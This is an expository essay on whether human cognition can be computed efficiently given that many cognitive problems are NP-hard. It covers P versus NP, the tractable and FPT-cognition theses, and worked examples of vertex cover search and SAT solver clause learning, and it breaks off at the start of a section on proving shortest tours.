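# Can human-level cognition be computed efficiently when its problems are hard in the worst case?

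## What makes a problem hard, and why does it matter for minds?

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem and how both grow as the input gets bigger. Many cognitive scientists treat thinking as a form of computation, so the theory is also relevant to psychology. A brain cannot be carrying out a computation that takes more steps than it could complete in a lifetime.

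Psychology faces three claims that are each plausible but hard to reconcile. First, people plan a day of errands, or guess what made a noise downstairs, mostly within seconds. Second, when researchers state such tasks as general mathematical problems, many are NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case in a feasible amount of time. Third, the brain is a slow, finite machine. The vision scientist John Tsotsos, in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017), cites an estimate by Feldman and Ballard that complex behaviours take fewer than 100 successive steps of neural processing. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, concluded that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, "because no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations".

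One answer is that the brain runs fast (polynomial-time) algorithms on narrower problems that resemble the general one, which it never solves. The other is that the underlying search is exponential, but the brain keeps it small with tricks suited to people's usual goals and surroundings. This leaves open where such tricks would come from. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) examines three theories, including the "adaptive toolbox" of simple decision rules, that all attribute a workable design to evolution.

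### Polynomial and exponential time

A problem here is a general question, and an instance is one particular input to it. In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a set of cities, the distances between them and a maximum route length. The question is whether some route visits every city exactly once, returns to its starting point and stays within the limit. One map with one limit is an instance. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the input is a logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true.

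The obvious way to solve both problems is to try every possibility. For SAT, this means writing out a truth table, which has 1,024 rows for 10 variables and 1,048,576 for 20 (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2018, *Tractability and the computational mind*). Each extra variable doubles the number of rows. An algorithm runs in exponential time when its running time multiplies by a constant factor like this each time the input grows by one unit, as 2ⁿ does. It runs in polynomial time when the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n².

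On an input of size 100, an n² algorithm takes 10,000 steps, which a machine running a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A 2ⁿ algorithm takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, and the same machine needs roughly 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time (2¹⁰ is about a thousand). Splitting the work across all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons in parallel would add about 36 units to the input size.

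Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives two technical reasons for drawing the line between easy and hard problems at polynomial time. The side on which a problem falls hardly ever depends on details of the machine or how the input is written down, and a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another polynomial-time algorithm is still polynomial. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any input anyone will ever see, but defends the line on the empirical grounds that, among the algorithms people have actually found, the polynomial-time ones have mostly been the ones that are fast in practice. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow for a brain. An n³ algorithm on a million inputs, about the number of fibres in one optic nerve, takes 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years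 at a billion steps a second.

This theory concerns Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936, and a brain does not look much like one. Applying it to brains depends on what Mole (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Computational Complexity*, calls the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, the assumption that no physical system on a human scale has an exponentially large speed advantage over a Turing machine. Nobody can prove this, since it is a claim about physics. The only likely exceptions come from quantum mechanics, and Mole judges the assumption safe for cognitive science so long as the brain is too large and too warm for quantum effects to matter to its computation.

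### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class whose yes answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given the right piece of evidence. The travelling salesman problem is in NP because an algorithm can add up the length of a proposed route and compare it with the limit. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", and Aaronson warns against reading it as "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.

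Computer scientists compare problems by reduction, a quick translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. They can give each country three true-or-false variables, which stand for "this country is red", "this country is green" and "this country is blue". They can then write a formula that is true exactly when every country has at least one true variable and no two neighbouring countries both have the variable for the same colour true. Some assignment of values satisfies this formula exactly when the map can be coloured, and the formula is not much longer than a description of the map. Any fast method for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, would therefore give a fast method for map colouring too.

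Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that every problem in NP translates into SAT. A problem with this property is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. Richard Karp showed in 1972 how to extend the result from SAT to other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. In *P Versus NP*, Karp concluded that "most combinatorial problems arising in practice are NP-complete". A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

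Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. Cook (2022) states it formally in *The P Versus NP Problem* as whether every language accepted by a nondeterministic algorithm in polynomial time is also accepted by a deterministic algorithm in polynomial time. The question remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 3 December 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he firmly believes P ≠ NP and just as firmly expects never to see a proof. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, the month before, but Fortnow noted that the result does not carry over to P and NP. Work on the complexity of cognition generally assumes P ≠ NP, so it uses "NP-hard" as shorthand for "has no polynomial-time algorithm".

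### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns worst-case complexity, the time an algorithm needs on the hardest instance of each size. People often take it to settle other questions.

| Question | Travelling salesman version | Does NP-hardness answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the hardest instance take? | The worst map with n cities | Yes: no polynomial-time algorithm handles every map, if P ≠ NP |
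| How long does an average instance take? | A map drawn at random in some stated way | No |
| How long does this instance take? | The map on the table | No |
| How long does a good-enough answer take? | A route within 5% of the shortest | No, that needs a separate proof |

Mole uses a lookup table to explain why theorists favour the worst case. Even the hardest function becomes easy on a few chosen inputs if someone works out the answers beforehand and stores them, so ease on some inputs reveals little about the function. But hardness proofs then rest on contrived cases. A well-known proof about the video game Tetris, for example, translates NP-hard logic puzzles into sequences of blocks. It shows that certain questions about the best possible play are hard to answer, even approximately, but it doesn't cover the random sequences that players actually meet. The difficulty of those sequences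 is a question for average-case complexity, which requires specifying a probability distribution over instances.

Hardness results constrain methods that must handle many different instances of a problem. A single instance has no complexity in the formal sense, because for any one map there is a short program that just prints the right answer. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* uses this to argue that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what humans or machines can do, because a solver may exploit some regularity in the case at hand. In an example from Szymanik and Verbrugge, all the cities lie on a circle, so the salesman simply goes round it. The post's conclusion is too strong, because someone who must deal with a long and varied stream of instances needs a general method.

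Tsotsos observes that people usually settle for good-enough answers rather than optimal ones. Someone drinking from a glass wants to get it to the mouth and does not care whether the path is the shortest. *Complexity no bar to AI*, an essay circulated on the forum LessWrong, argues that machines can settle for good-enough answers too, since a 99.999% approximation is plenty for designing new technology. Accepting an approximate answer makes some hard problems easy, but some problems are NP-hard even to approximate.

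Another objection is that the theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, while the inputs of daily life are small. Szymanik and Verbrugge reply that nobody can name a natural upper bound on those inputs, and that unlimited size is an idealisation like the point masses of Newtonian physics. *A Note On Tractability and AI* offers a more modest interpretation that is probably more useful for psychology. It takes a hardness result to imply a limit on the size of instance that a finite system can solve comfortably, and this limit varies with the problem. For example, checking every row of a truth table is feasible for 20 variables but not for 100. In *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, van Rooij describes the practical danger as a model that works in a toy domain but cannot scale to real-world complexity.

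### The function and the algorithm

Hardness is a property of problems, so we must specify which problem a mind is solving before we can ask whether it is hard. The standard framework for doing this comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of understanding any information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes its representations and procedure, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, define the first two levels mathematically. A computational-level theory of a capacity is a function f from a set of inputs I to a set of outputs O, and an algorithmic-level theory specifies a procedure that produces f(i) for every input i in I.

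A slow algorithm is no evidence that the function it computes is hard. One could sort a list by generating every possible ordering and stopping at the one in sequence, which takes more than exponential time, yet many fast sorting algorithms exist. But if the function itself is NP-hard, no change of algorithm will make it polynomial. Tsotsos faults Marr for overlooking this, since a theorist can write down a sensible computational-level theory that no physical device could carry out. He proposes a further level of analysis at which one checks the problem against the available resources. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, examines a similar general constraint, that human cognitive capacities are limited to functions that can be computed with realistic resources.

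The distinction also clears up an ambiguity in the word "heuristic", which covers any rule that speeds up a search or usually gives a good answer, without a guarantee for every instance. A rule that only reorders the options in a search that would eventually cover all of them doesn't change the function being computed, but a rule that sometimes returns a different answer does. The two answers to the puzzle are closer than they first look, because an exponential algorithm that finishes quickly on every input a person ever meets is a fast algorithm on that restricted set of inputs. They still disagree about whether anyone can describe that set.

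### Cognitive tasks with hardness proofs

One of the clearest hardness results concerns probabilistic reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Inference means computing the probability of one thing given others, such as the probability of a burglar given a noise and a barking dog. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, and Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially because such networks can encode SAT. Each variable of a formula is represented by a fair coin flip, and further nodes compute the formula from the flips. The last node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

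Dagum and Luby later proved that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard too. But they also showed that a randomised algorithm gives a good approximation in polynomial time if no conditional probability in the network is too extreme. This condition rules out the nodes that a SAT encoding needs, which behave almost like logic gates. Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence is also NP-hard in general, and remains so under various restrictions on the shape of the network.

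Planning is apparently harder. Bylander studied a simplified form of STRIPS, a classic planning formalism in which a state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false, and an action has preconditions that must hold and postconditions it brings about. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) still build on this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

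Severe restrictions do make planning easier. When actions can make facts true but never false, a plan needs no more steps than there are facts, and the problem drops to NP-complete. When each action has one postcondition and only positive preconditions (facts that must be true), planning takes polynomial time. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, the textbook task of rearranging stacks of blocks, falls in this class, since one can always unstack everything and build the goal up from the table. Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world, however, is NP-hard.

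The hardness result for vision is weaker than Cooper's or Bylander's because it depends on a judgement about which algorithms a brain could run. Tsotsos analysed "unbounded" visual matching, the task of deciding whether a goal image occurs within a larger one without using knowledge of the target to guide the search. Any subset of the pixels might be the match, as when one looks for a hexagon in a sky full of stars, and the number of subsets is exponential in the number of pixels. Kube objected that the problem as posed has non-exponential solutions. Tsotsos agreed but ruled them out because they rely on components with no biological counterpart, and acknowledged that this is a non-standard use of complexity theory.

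Similar findings exist for analogy, language and logical reasoning. A table in van Rooij's lecture *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (2018) lists fifteen theories of cognition as "purportedly" intractable.

Each of these results applies to a problem as a theorist formally defined it, and people's everyday competence is evidence that the definition may be wrong. Tsotsos argues that because human vision shows no sign of intractability, the brain must be solving a different version of the problem. Mole points out a gap in this reasoning, which is that a brain could also get by with simple methods on a hard problem if the person never happened to meet the hard cases. For most everyday problems, nobody knows how lucky a person would have to be to avoid those cases.

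## Must the brain run polynomial-time algorithms?

According to the tractable cognition thesis, the mind can compute only functions that are computable with realistic resources. A strict form, the P-cognition thesis, sets the limit at polynomial time. If the strict form is true and P ≠ NP, then any theory on which people solve every instance of an NP-hard problem is wrong, however well it fits laboratory data. Marcello Frixione argued for the polynomial limit in 2001. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, named the P-cognition thesis and argued that it rules out too much.

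### From finite brains to polynomial time

The tractable cognition thesis assumes that cognitive capacities compute functions and that people have limited resources for computing them. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) notes that these resources are limited whether thinking happens in the brain alone or also involves the body and its surroundings, since all of these are finite.

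Van Rooij's premise about computing requires only that a capacity turn inputs into outputs by some definite process, so both neural networks and programs that manipulate symbols qualify. The premise would fail for a system that cycled through its states forever without producing an output.

A minority of writers deny that algorithmic limits apply to minds. Eric Holloway argues in Mind Matters' *An Alternative to the Tractable Cognition Thesis* that people use different algorithms for different instances, that no computable process could discover all these algorithms, and that the mind must therefore solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time by "creating information". Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) also uses intractability to argue that the mind is not a machine. But Holloway concedes that people cannot easily find optimal solutions to large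 NP-complete problems, as one would expect if the mind had ordinary computational limits. People can also sometimes find a good algorithm without having a method that always finds one. Van Rooij adds that when the model of an easy task is intractable, the criterion of tractability may be wrong instead of the model.

The step from "realistic" to "polynomial" also requires an assumption about hardware, which Mole calls the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. Van Rooij's version is the invariance thesis, that running times on any two reasonable computing machines differ by at most a polynomial amount. An algorithm that takes n² steps on one machine might take n⁴ on another, but a problem that needs exponential time on one needs it on the other too. Reasonable machines here include neural networks but not machines with unlimited parallel processing.

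The remaining premise is that polynomial time is the right cutoff for plausible models of cognition. Supporters treat running in polynomial time only as a necessary condition. Van de Pol and colleagues stress that a polynomial-time model of a cognitive capacity may still be implausible for other reasons.

### What parallelism can buy

Having billions of neurons working at once does not free the brain from this limit. With S processors, a computation of f(n) steps takes at least f(n)/S units of time, and longer when some steps have to wait for others. If all 86 billion neurons could share a job perfectly and each took 100 steps a second, they would finish an n³ algorithm on an input of size one million in about 32 hours, compared with 32 years for a machine running a billion steps a second. A 2ⁿ algorithm on an input of size 100 would still take them 4.7 billion years.

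Parallelism can therefore make a slow polynomial computation practical, which matters greatly for vision, where the inputs are large. It cannot do the same for an exponential computation unless the number of processors also grows exponentially with the input. Van Rooij points out that the brain would then run short of space instead of time.

Randomness does not help much either. NP is sometimes defined using a "nondeterministic" machine, which accepts an input if any one of its possible runs ends in a yes. The partly random firing of neurons does not make the brain such a machine, because a random device follows only one run at a time. If exactly one assignment satisfies a formula with 100 variables, a random guess finds it with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

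### Why P may be too strict

Researchers who accept the P-cognition thesis have responded to hardness results in different ways. Oaksford and Chater concluded that psychologists should give up logic-based theories of everyday reasoning, because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. Van Rooij thinks this goes too far, because a single hardness result cannot refute a whole framework, and the Bayesian framework that Oaksford and Chater prefer has hardness results of its own. Levesque responded to the same difficulty with logic by proposing that people reason with a restricted form of it. Van Rooij favours this kind of repair over a third response, keeping the intractable theory and supposing that heuristics compute it.

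Repairing a theory means finding a restriction that makes the problem easy enough. Under the P-cognition thesis, "easy enough" means solvable in polynomial time. In 2008, van Rooij objected that this test treats the input as a whole, although some parts of it may contribute far more to the difficulty than others.

SAT, for example, can be solved by checking every row of a formula's truth table, which Szymanik and Verbrugge note takes about n × 2ᵏ steps for a formula of length n with k variables. The truth table for a formula 1,000 symbols long with only three variables has eight rows, so checking them takes about 8,000 steps. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables but only linearly with the formula's length.

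The computer scientists Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed parameterized complexity theory, which makes this idea precise. The theory measures running time against both the input size n and a parameter k, which can be any numerical feature of the input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where c is a fixed number and f depends only on k. The function f may grow exponentially or faster.

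### Vertex cover, step by step

The standard illustration is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Given a graph and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most k nodes touches every edge. For example, if the nodes are guests and the edges join guests who quarrel, the problem is to decide whether dropping at most k guests would leave no quarrelling pair.

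A search can exploit the fact that at least one guest from every quarrelling pair has to go:

1. Pick any remaining edge.
2. Branch into two cases, one that puts the first end of the edge in the cover and one that puts the second end in.
3. In each case, delete the chosen node and all its edges, and reduce the number of nodes still allowed by one.
4. Stop with a yes if no edges remain. Abandon the branch if edges remain but no more nodes are allowed.

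Suppose that Ann quarrels with Bob, Bob with Cal, Cal with Dee, and Dee with Eve, and that the host will drop at most two people. The search starts with the quarrel between Ann and Bob. If the host drops Ann, three quarrels remain, and dropping one more person can't settle them all. If the host drops Bob instead, only Dee's quarrels with Cal and Eve remain. Dropping Dee settles both, so dropping two people is enough.

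Each step along a branch uses up one of the k permitted nodes, so no branch is more than k steps deep and there are at most 2ᵏ branches. With 1,000 nodes and k = 10, there are at most 1,024 branches, and if each takes about 1,000 steps of bookkeeping, the whole search takes about a million steps. Checking every subset of the nodes would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits. Even checking only the subsets of exactly ten nodes would take more than eight million years at a billion subsets a second.

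Van Rooij's own version adds either a node or all of its neighbours to the cover at each branch, which gives the same bound of 2ᵏ. She also describes a way to shrink the graph before the search begins. Nodes with no edges can be ignored, and any node with more than k edges must be in the cover, because leaving it out would mean including all of its neighbours, which is more than k nodes. Once neither rule applies, a graph with more than k(k + 1) nodes cannot have a cover of size k. For k = 10, at most 110 nodes are left to search, however large the original graph was.

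Computer scientists call this shrinking kernelization, and a problem is FPT exactly when it can be shrunk this way. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, see a parallel with experiments in which people turn a complicated problem into a simpler one with the same solution. They suggest looking for a mental mechanism that does this, but they offer no direct evidence for one.

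### The FPT-cognition thesis

Van Rooij replaces the P-cognition thesis with the FPT-cognition thesis, under which cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. Every problem in P meets this condition, and so do some NP-hard problems. The thesis is a more precise version of the idea that the brain runs exponential searches but keeps them small.

Without the words "small in practice", the thesis would exclude almost nothing, because any problem in NP is FPT if the parameter is the size of the whole input. How small the parameter must be depends on the function f. For vertex cover with k = 10, shrinking the graph to 110 nodes and then trying every subset of those nodes is also an FPT method, but it could mean trying 2¹¹⁰ subsets. The branching search is much faster, but with 1,000 nodes it still needs about a billion steps at k = 20 and a billion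 billion at k = 50. Van Rooij acknowledges that her thesis is less formal than the one it replaces, and that psychologists would need evidence about the sizes of parameters to apply it.

A defender of the P-cognition thesis could correctly reply that if k never exceeds 10 in daily life, the problem people actually face is vertex cover with k at most 10, which is in P. But being in P for each fixed k is a weak requirement. The dominating set problem, which asks for k nodes such that every other node is joined to at least one of them, also meets it, because trying every set of k nodes takes roughly nᵏ steps. With 1,000 nodes and k = 10, that is 10³⁰ steps, compared with a million for vertex cover. Dominating set is W[1]-hard, the counterpart of NP-hardness in parameterized complexity, so theorists do not expect any FPT algorithm for it with this parameter.

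The choice of parameter also matters. Keeping the number of edges per node small doesn't make vertex cover tractable, because the problem remains NP-hard even when no node has more than four edges. Psychologists who claim that everyday cases are easy because they are "simple" must specify which kind of simplicity they mean and prove that it makes those cases tractable.

Martignon and Schmitt consider even the polynomial-time limit too generous, because they think anything beyond quadratic time, or n² steps, is too complicated for cognition. Van Rooij replies that an exponential algorithm can be faster than a quadratic one. For example, if a parameter k is 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ + n steps takes fewer steps than one that takes n² once the input has 33 items.

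### Parameters that are small in daily life

The visual matching problem that Tsotsos studied shows how the idea applies to a cognitive model. In van Rooij's simplified version, the inputs are an image and a target with the same number of pixels, and each pixel's brightness is a whole number. Every pair of corresponding pixels has a difference in brightness and a "correlation", which is the product of the two brightness values. The question is whether some subset of the pixels has a total difference below one threshold and a total correlation above another. Tsotsos proved this problem NP-hard.

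Kube's algorithm goes through the pixels one by one while keeping a table. For each possible total difference, the table records the highest total correlation that any selection of the pixels processed so far can achieve. For each new pixel, the algorithm updates every entry by comparing the best selection that includes the pixel with the best one that leaves it out. The number of steps is at most about the largest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. With 1,000 pixels and 100 levels of brightness, that is about 100 million steps.

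The method does not show that P = NP, because it is not a polynomial-time algorithm in the strict sense. Its running time grows in proportion to the brightness values, and adding a single digit to those values can make them ten times larger. But recognising a face does not require brightness values with hundreds of digits. Van Rooij points out that Kube had in effect shown the problem to be FPT, with the largest brightness value as the parameter. This makes the function feasible to compute, although Tsotsos's doubts about whether neurons could carry out such a method still apply.

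Van de Pol and colleagues applied the same approach to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They modelled it as the updating of beliefs about beliefs, in a logic that represents what each person considers possible and how events change this. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, like Bylander's planning problem. It becomes tractable when limits are placed on both the number of successive happenings to track and the number of different events that each happening might have been. Limiting the depth of nesting, as in "you believe that I believe that you believe", does not make it tractable, although many psychologists had suspected that nesting caused the difficulty.

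That is a plausible description of an ordinary conversation, but it doesn't explain why people do markedly worse from about the fourth level of nesting onwards, as several studies have found. If nesting is not the source of intractability, the drop probably has another cause, such as limited memory.

For the travelling salesman problem, a suitable parameter is the number of cities inside the loop made by a rubber band stretched around all the cities. For human communication, *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* describes an analysis by van Rooij and others that found several sets of restrictions under which an intractable model becomes tractable. In each case the mathematics shows which quantities would have to be small. Whether they are small in the situations people meet is an empirical question.

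### The finite-brain objection

Besold and Robere consider an extreme version of the objection that everyday inputs are too small for complexity theory to matter. In this version, any physical computer has a fixed amount of memory, so it is no more powerful than a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of internal states, and results about unlimited inputs do not apply to it.

The objection is right that small inputs can be misleading. For n from 2 to about 160, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is faster than a polynomial one that takes n³. At n = 100, the exponential algorithm takes about 14,000 steps and the polynomial one takes a million.

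Timing people on small inputs would not settle which kind of algorithm they use either. Between 10 and 20 items, the running times of an exponential algorithm that takes 1.1ⁿ steps and a polynomial one that takes n¹·⁴ steps both grow by a factor of about 2.6. If the two take equal time at 10 items, they differ by at most about 10% over this range, and ordinary variation in people's response times could easily hide that difference.

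In *Descriptive Complexity, Computational Tractability, and the Logical and Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics*, Pantsar (2020) concludes that complexity classes can serve as rough guidelines for psychology but not as strict limits. An NP-complete function may be a good model of what people do on the inputs they handle.

Besold and Robere keep the theory but interpret hardness as a limit on the size of the instances people can solve comfortably. They take the P-cognition thesis to mean that "humans can comfortably solve non-trivial instances" of a problem, with the exact size depending on the problem. The table shows how much the growth rate matters when a system can take only a fixed number of steps.

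| Steps the algorithm takes | Largest input with a million steps | With a billion steps | With a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 144 | 217 | 289 |
| 2ⁿ | 19 | 29 | 39 |
| 2ᵏ × n, with k = 10 | 976 | about 977,000 | about 977 million |

With a million steps, the 1.1ⁿ algorithm can handle larger inputs than the n³ algorithm. With more steps, the n³ algorithm soon handles larger ones, while the 2ⁿ algorithm can handle only a few dozen items in either case. We can therefore infer little about whether a finite brain can solve an "exponential" problem unless we also know the rate of growth and the size of the inputs.

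Van Rooij accepts that intractability is not an issue when the whole input is small, and her thesis already covers that case. But for many tasks the input is not small, even if the laboratory version is. Pantsar treats this as a reason to find out how large the relevant inputs are for each capacity, and suggests that the physical limits of the senses may keep them small enough. That looks optimistic, at least for vision. In a trillion steps, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle at most 39 items, and an optic nerve has a million fibres. A brain that copes with such inputs must rely on something other than small input size to limit its computation.

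Pantsar's other criticism is that a problem's complexity is measured by the resources the best possible algorithm needs, but people often use worse algorithms. In mathematics, for example, they draw diagrams and move symbols around on paper, which adds steps that an efficient program would leave out. In *Cognitive and Computational Complexity*, Pantsar (2019) calls the methods that suit human problem solvers "humanly optimal" and expects them to vary between cultures and individuals.

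This weakens the link between complexity and human performance in only one direction. A problem in P may still be hard for people because they use a slow method. But Pantsar agrees that no human method can take fewer steps than the best possible algorithm, so a worse method cannot make an intractable problem tractable. If people quickly solve large instances of a problem that is NP-hard in general, the explanation must be which instances they are given or what counts as a solution.

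## How do programs solve NP-hard problems in practice?

Engineers solve NP-hard problems every day. Chip designers, for example, turn the question of whether a circuit can ever behave incorrectly into a SAT formula and give it to a program called a SAT solver. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2022) lists other uses in computational biology, packaging design and financial trading. It reports that the best programs can often handle practical problems with tens of thousands of variables and, in some cases, more than a million constraints. A truth table for 10,000 variables would have 2^10,000 rows, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

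Some of these programs always give the right answer when they finish, but they aren't guaranteed to finish soon. Others stop quickly with an answer that may not be the best. A brain could in principle use either method.

### Better worst-case algorithms are not the reason

Theorists have found algorithms that are faster than checking every row of the truth table, even on the worst formulas. Most of this work concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause has at most three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, John D. Cook (2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer whose running time multiplies by about 1.618 for each extra variable, instead of by 2. For 100 variables, this cuts the number of cases from 1.3 × 10³⁰ to about 8 × 10²⁰,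 which would still take 25,000 years to check at a billion cases a second.

The exponential time hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently disproved it. The running time of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. It is still more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

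The new algorithms do not help solve formulas that arise in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Practical SAT solvers, by contrast, take exponential time in the worst case but finish on many large formulas.

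### How a SAT solver searches

Suppose a host is choosing among eight possible guests and has to respect eight conditions:

1. If Ann and Dee both come, Eve must come.
2. If Dee comes, Fay must come.
3. Eve and Fay cannot both come.
4. Dee or Gus must come.
5. Dee or Hal must come.
6. Ann, Gus and Hal cannot all come.
7. Bob or Cal must come.
8. If Bob and Cal both come, Ann must come.

Each condition is a clause. The first means "Ann stays away, or Dee stays away, or Eve comes". There are 2⁸ = 256 possible guest lists.

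The solver starts by choosing a variable and giving it a value, such as inviting Ann. No condition forces anything yet, so it also invites Bob, Cal and Dee. Now condition 1 forces Eve to come and condition 2 forces Fay to come. Working out such forced values is called propagation, and it needs no guessing. But condition 3 forbids Eve and Fay from both coming, so the solver has reached a conflict.

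The solver then traces the conflict back to its causes. Eve had to come because of Ann and Dee, and Fay had to come because of Dee. Bob and Cal did not contribute to the conflict. The solver therefore adds a new clause, called a learned clause, to the formula: "Ann and Dee cannot both come."

The learned clause rules out inviting both Ann and Dee. The solver cancels its choices of Dee, Cal and Bob in one jump, back to the point where it had invited only Ann. The clause now keeps Dee away, so conditions 4 and 5 force Gus and Hal to come, which violates condition 6. This second conflict depends only on the choice to invite Ann, so the solver learns that Ann cannot come at all.

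With Ann out, the solver invites Bob, and condition 8 excludes Cal. The solver then invites Dee, which requires inviting Fay and excluding Eve. Every condition now holds, whether or not Gus and Hal are invited.

| What the solver does | Guest lists it rules out |
|---|---|
| Propagates from Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee to a conflict | 16 |
| Learns that Ann and Dee cannot both come | 48 more |
| Propagates from Ann alone to a conflict and learns that Ann cannot come | 64 more |
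| Invites Bob, which forces Cal out | 32 more |
| Invites Dee, which forces Fay in and Eve out | 12 more |

The four lists left under these choices all work, and the solver never looks at the other 80.

Jumping back doesn't rule out any lists by itself, but it saves the solver from repeating work. A simpler program that only reversed its latest choice after each conflict would have hit six conflicts instead of two, because it would have run into the same problem with Ann for each combination of Bob and Cal. If the host had asked 20 unrelated people between Ann and Dee, the simpler program could have hit the same two conflicts more than a million times each, while the solver that learns clauses would still have hit each of them once.

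Shorter learned clauses help more, because a clause with k alternatives rules out one in 2ᵏ of all possible assignments. The clause about Ann and Dee removes a quarter of them, the clause about Ann alone removes half, and a clause with 30 alternatives would remove less than a billionth. A search that takes exponential time in the worst case can therefore finish quickly when its conflicts produce short clauses, which depends on the formula.

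Solvers also restart from time to time, dropping all their current choices but keeping the learned clauses. Otherwise, an unlucky early choice can trap a solver in a huge part of the search tree that contains no solution. After a restart, solvers typically begin with the variables involved in recent conflicts. The guest example needed no restart, because learning that Ann cannot come had already taken the solver back to the beginning.

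Slides from the University of Freiburg comparing three decades of solvers identify GRASP (1997) and Chaff (2001) as the seminal programs of this type. Earlier solvers already chose variables and propagated forced values but did not learn clauses.

### What SAT solvers can do now

If a formula has no solution, the solver eventually learns clauses that contradict each other. The list of learned clauses then serves as a proof, which a separate program can check. The SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, accepts a "no solution" answer only with such a proof.

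*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. Some formulas and proofs were so large that several runs crashed when they tried to use 20 gigabytes of memory.

The 2026 results come from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe that entered the competition. The best entry in each track solved the following number of formulas.

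| Hardware | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The last two results both come from Mallob, the group's own solver. With 25 times as many cores, it solved about the same number of formulas in a fifth of the time. The comparison is rough, but it is relevant to the brain, which is highly parallel. Clause learning is hard to divide among many processors because each choice depends on what the solver learned from earlier conflicts.

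These totals don't measure the share of all formulas that solvers can handle, because the organisers change the set every year and choose it to be challenging. In the SAT Competition rules, they ask each entrant to submit at least ten formulas that MiniSat, an older solver, cannot solve within a minute but the entrant's own solver can solve within an hour.

### Proving that a tour is the shortest

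A shortest tour is harder to confirm than a satisfying assignment. Anyone can check that a guest list meets eight conditions, but a program can show that a tour is the shortest only by ruling out every other tour.

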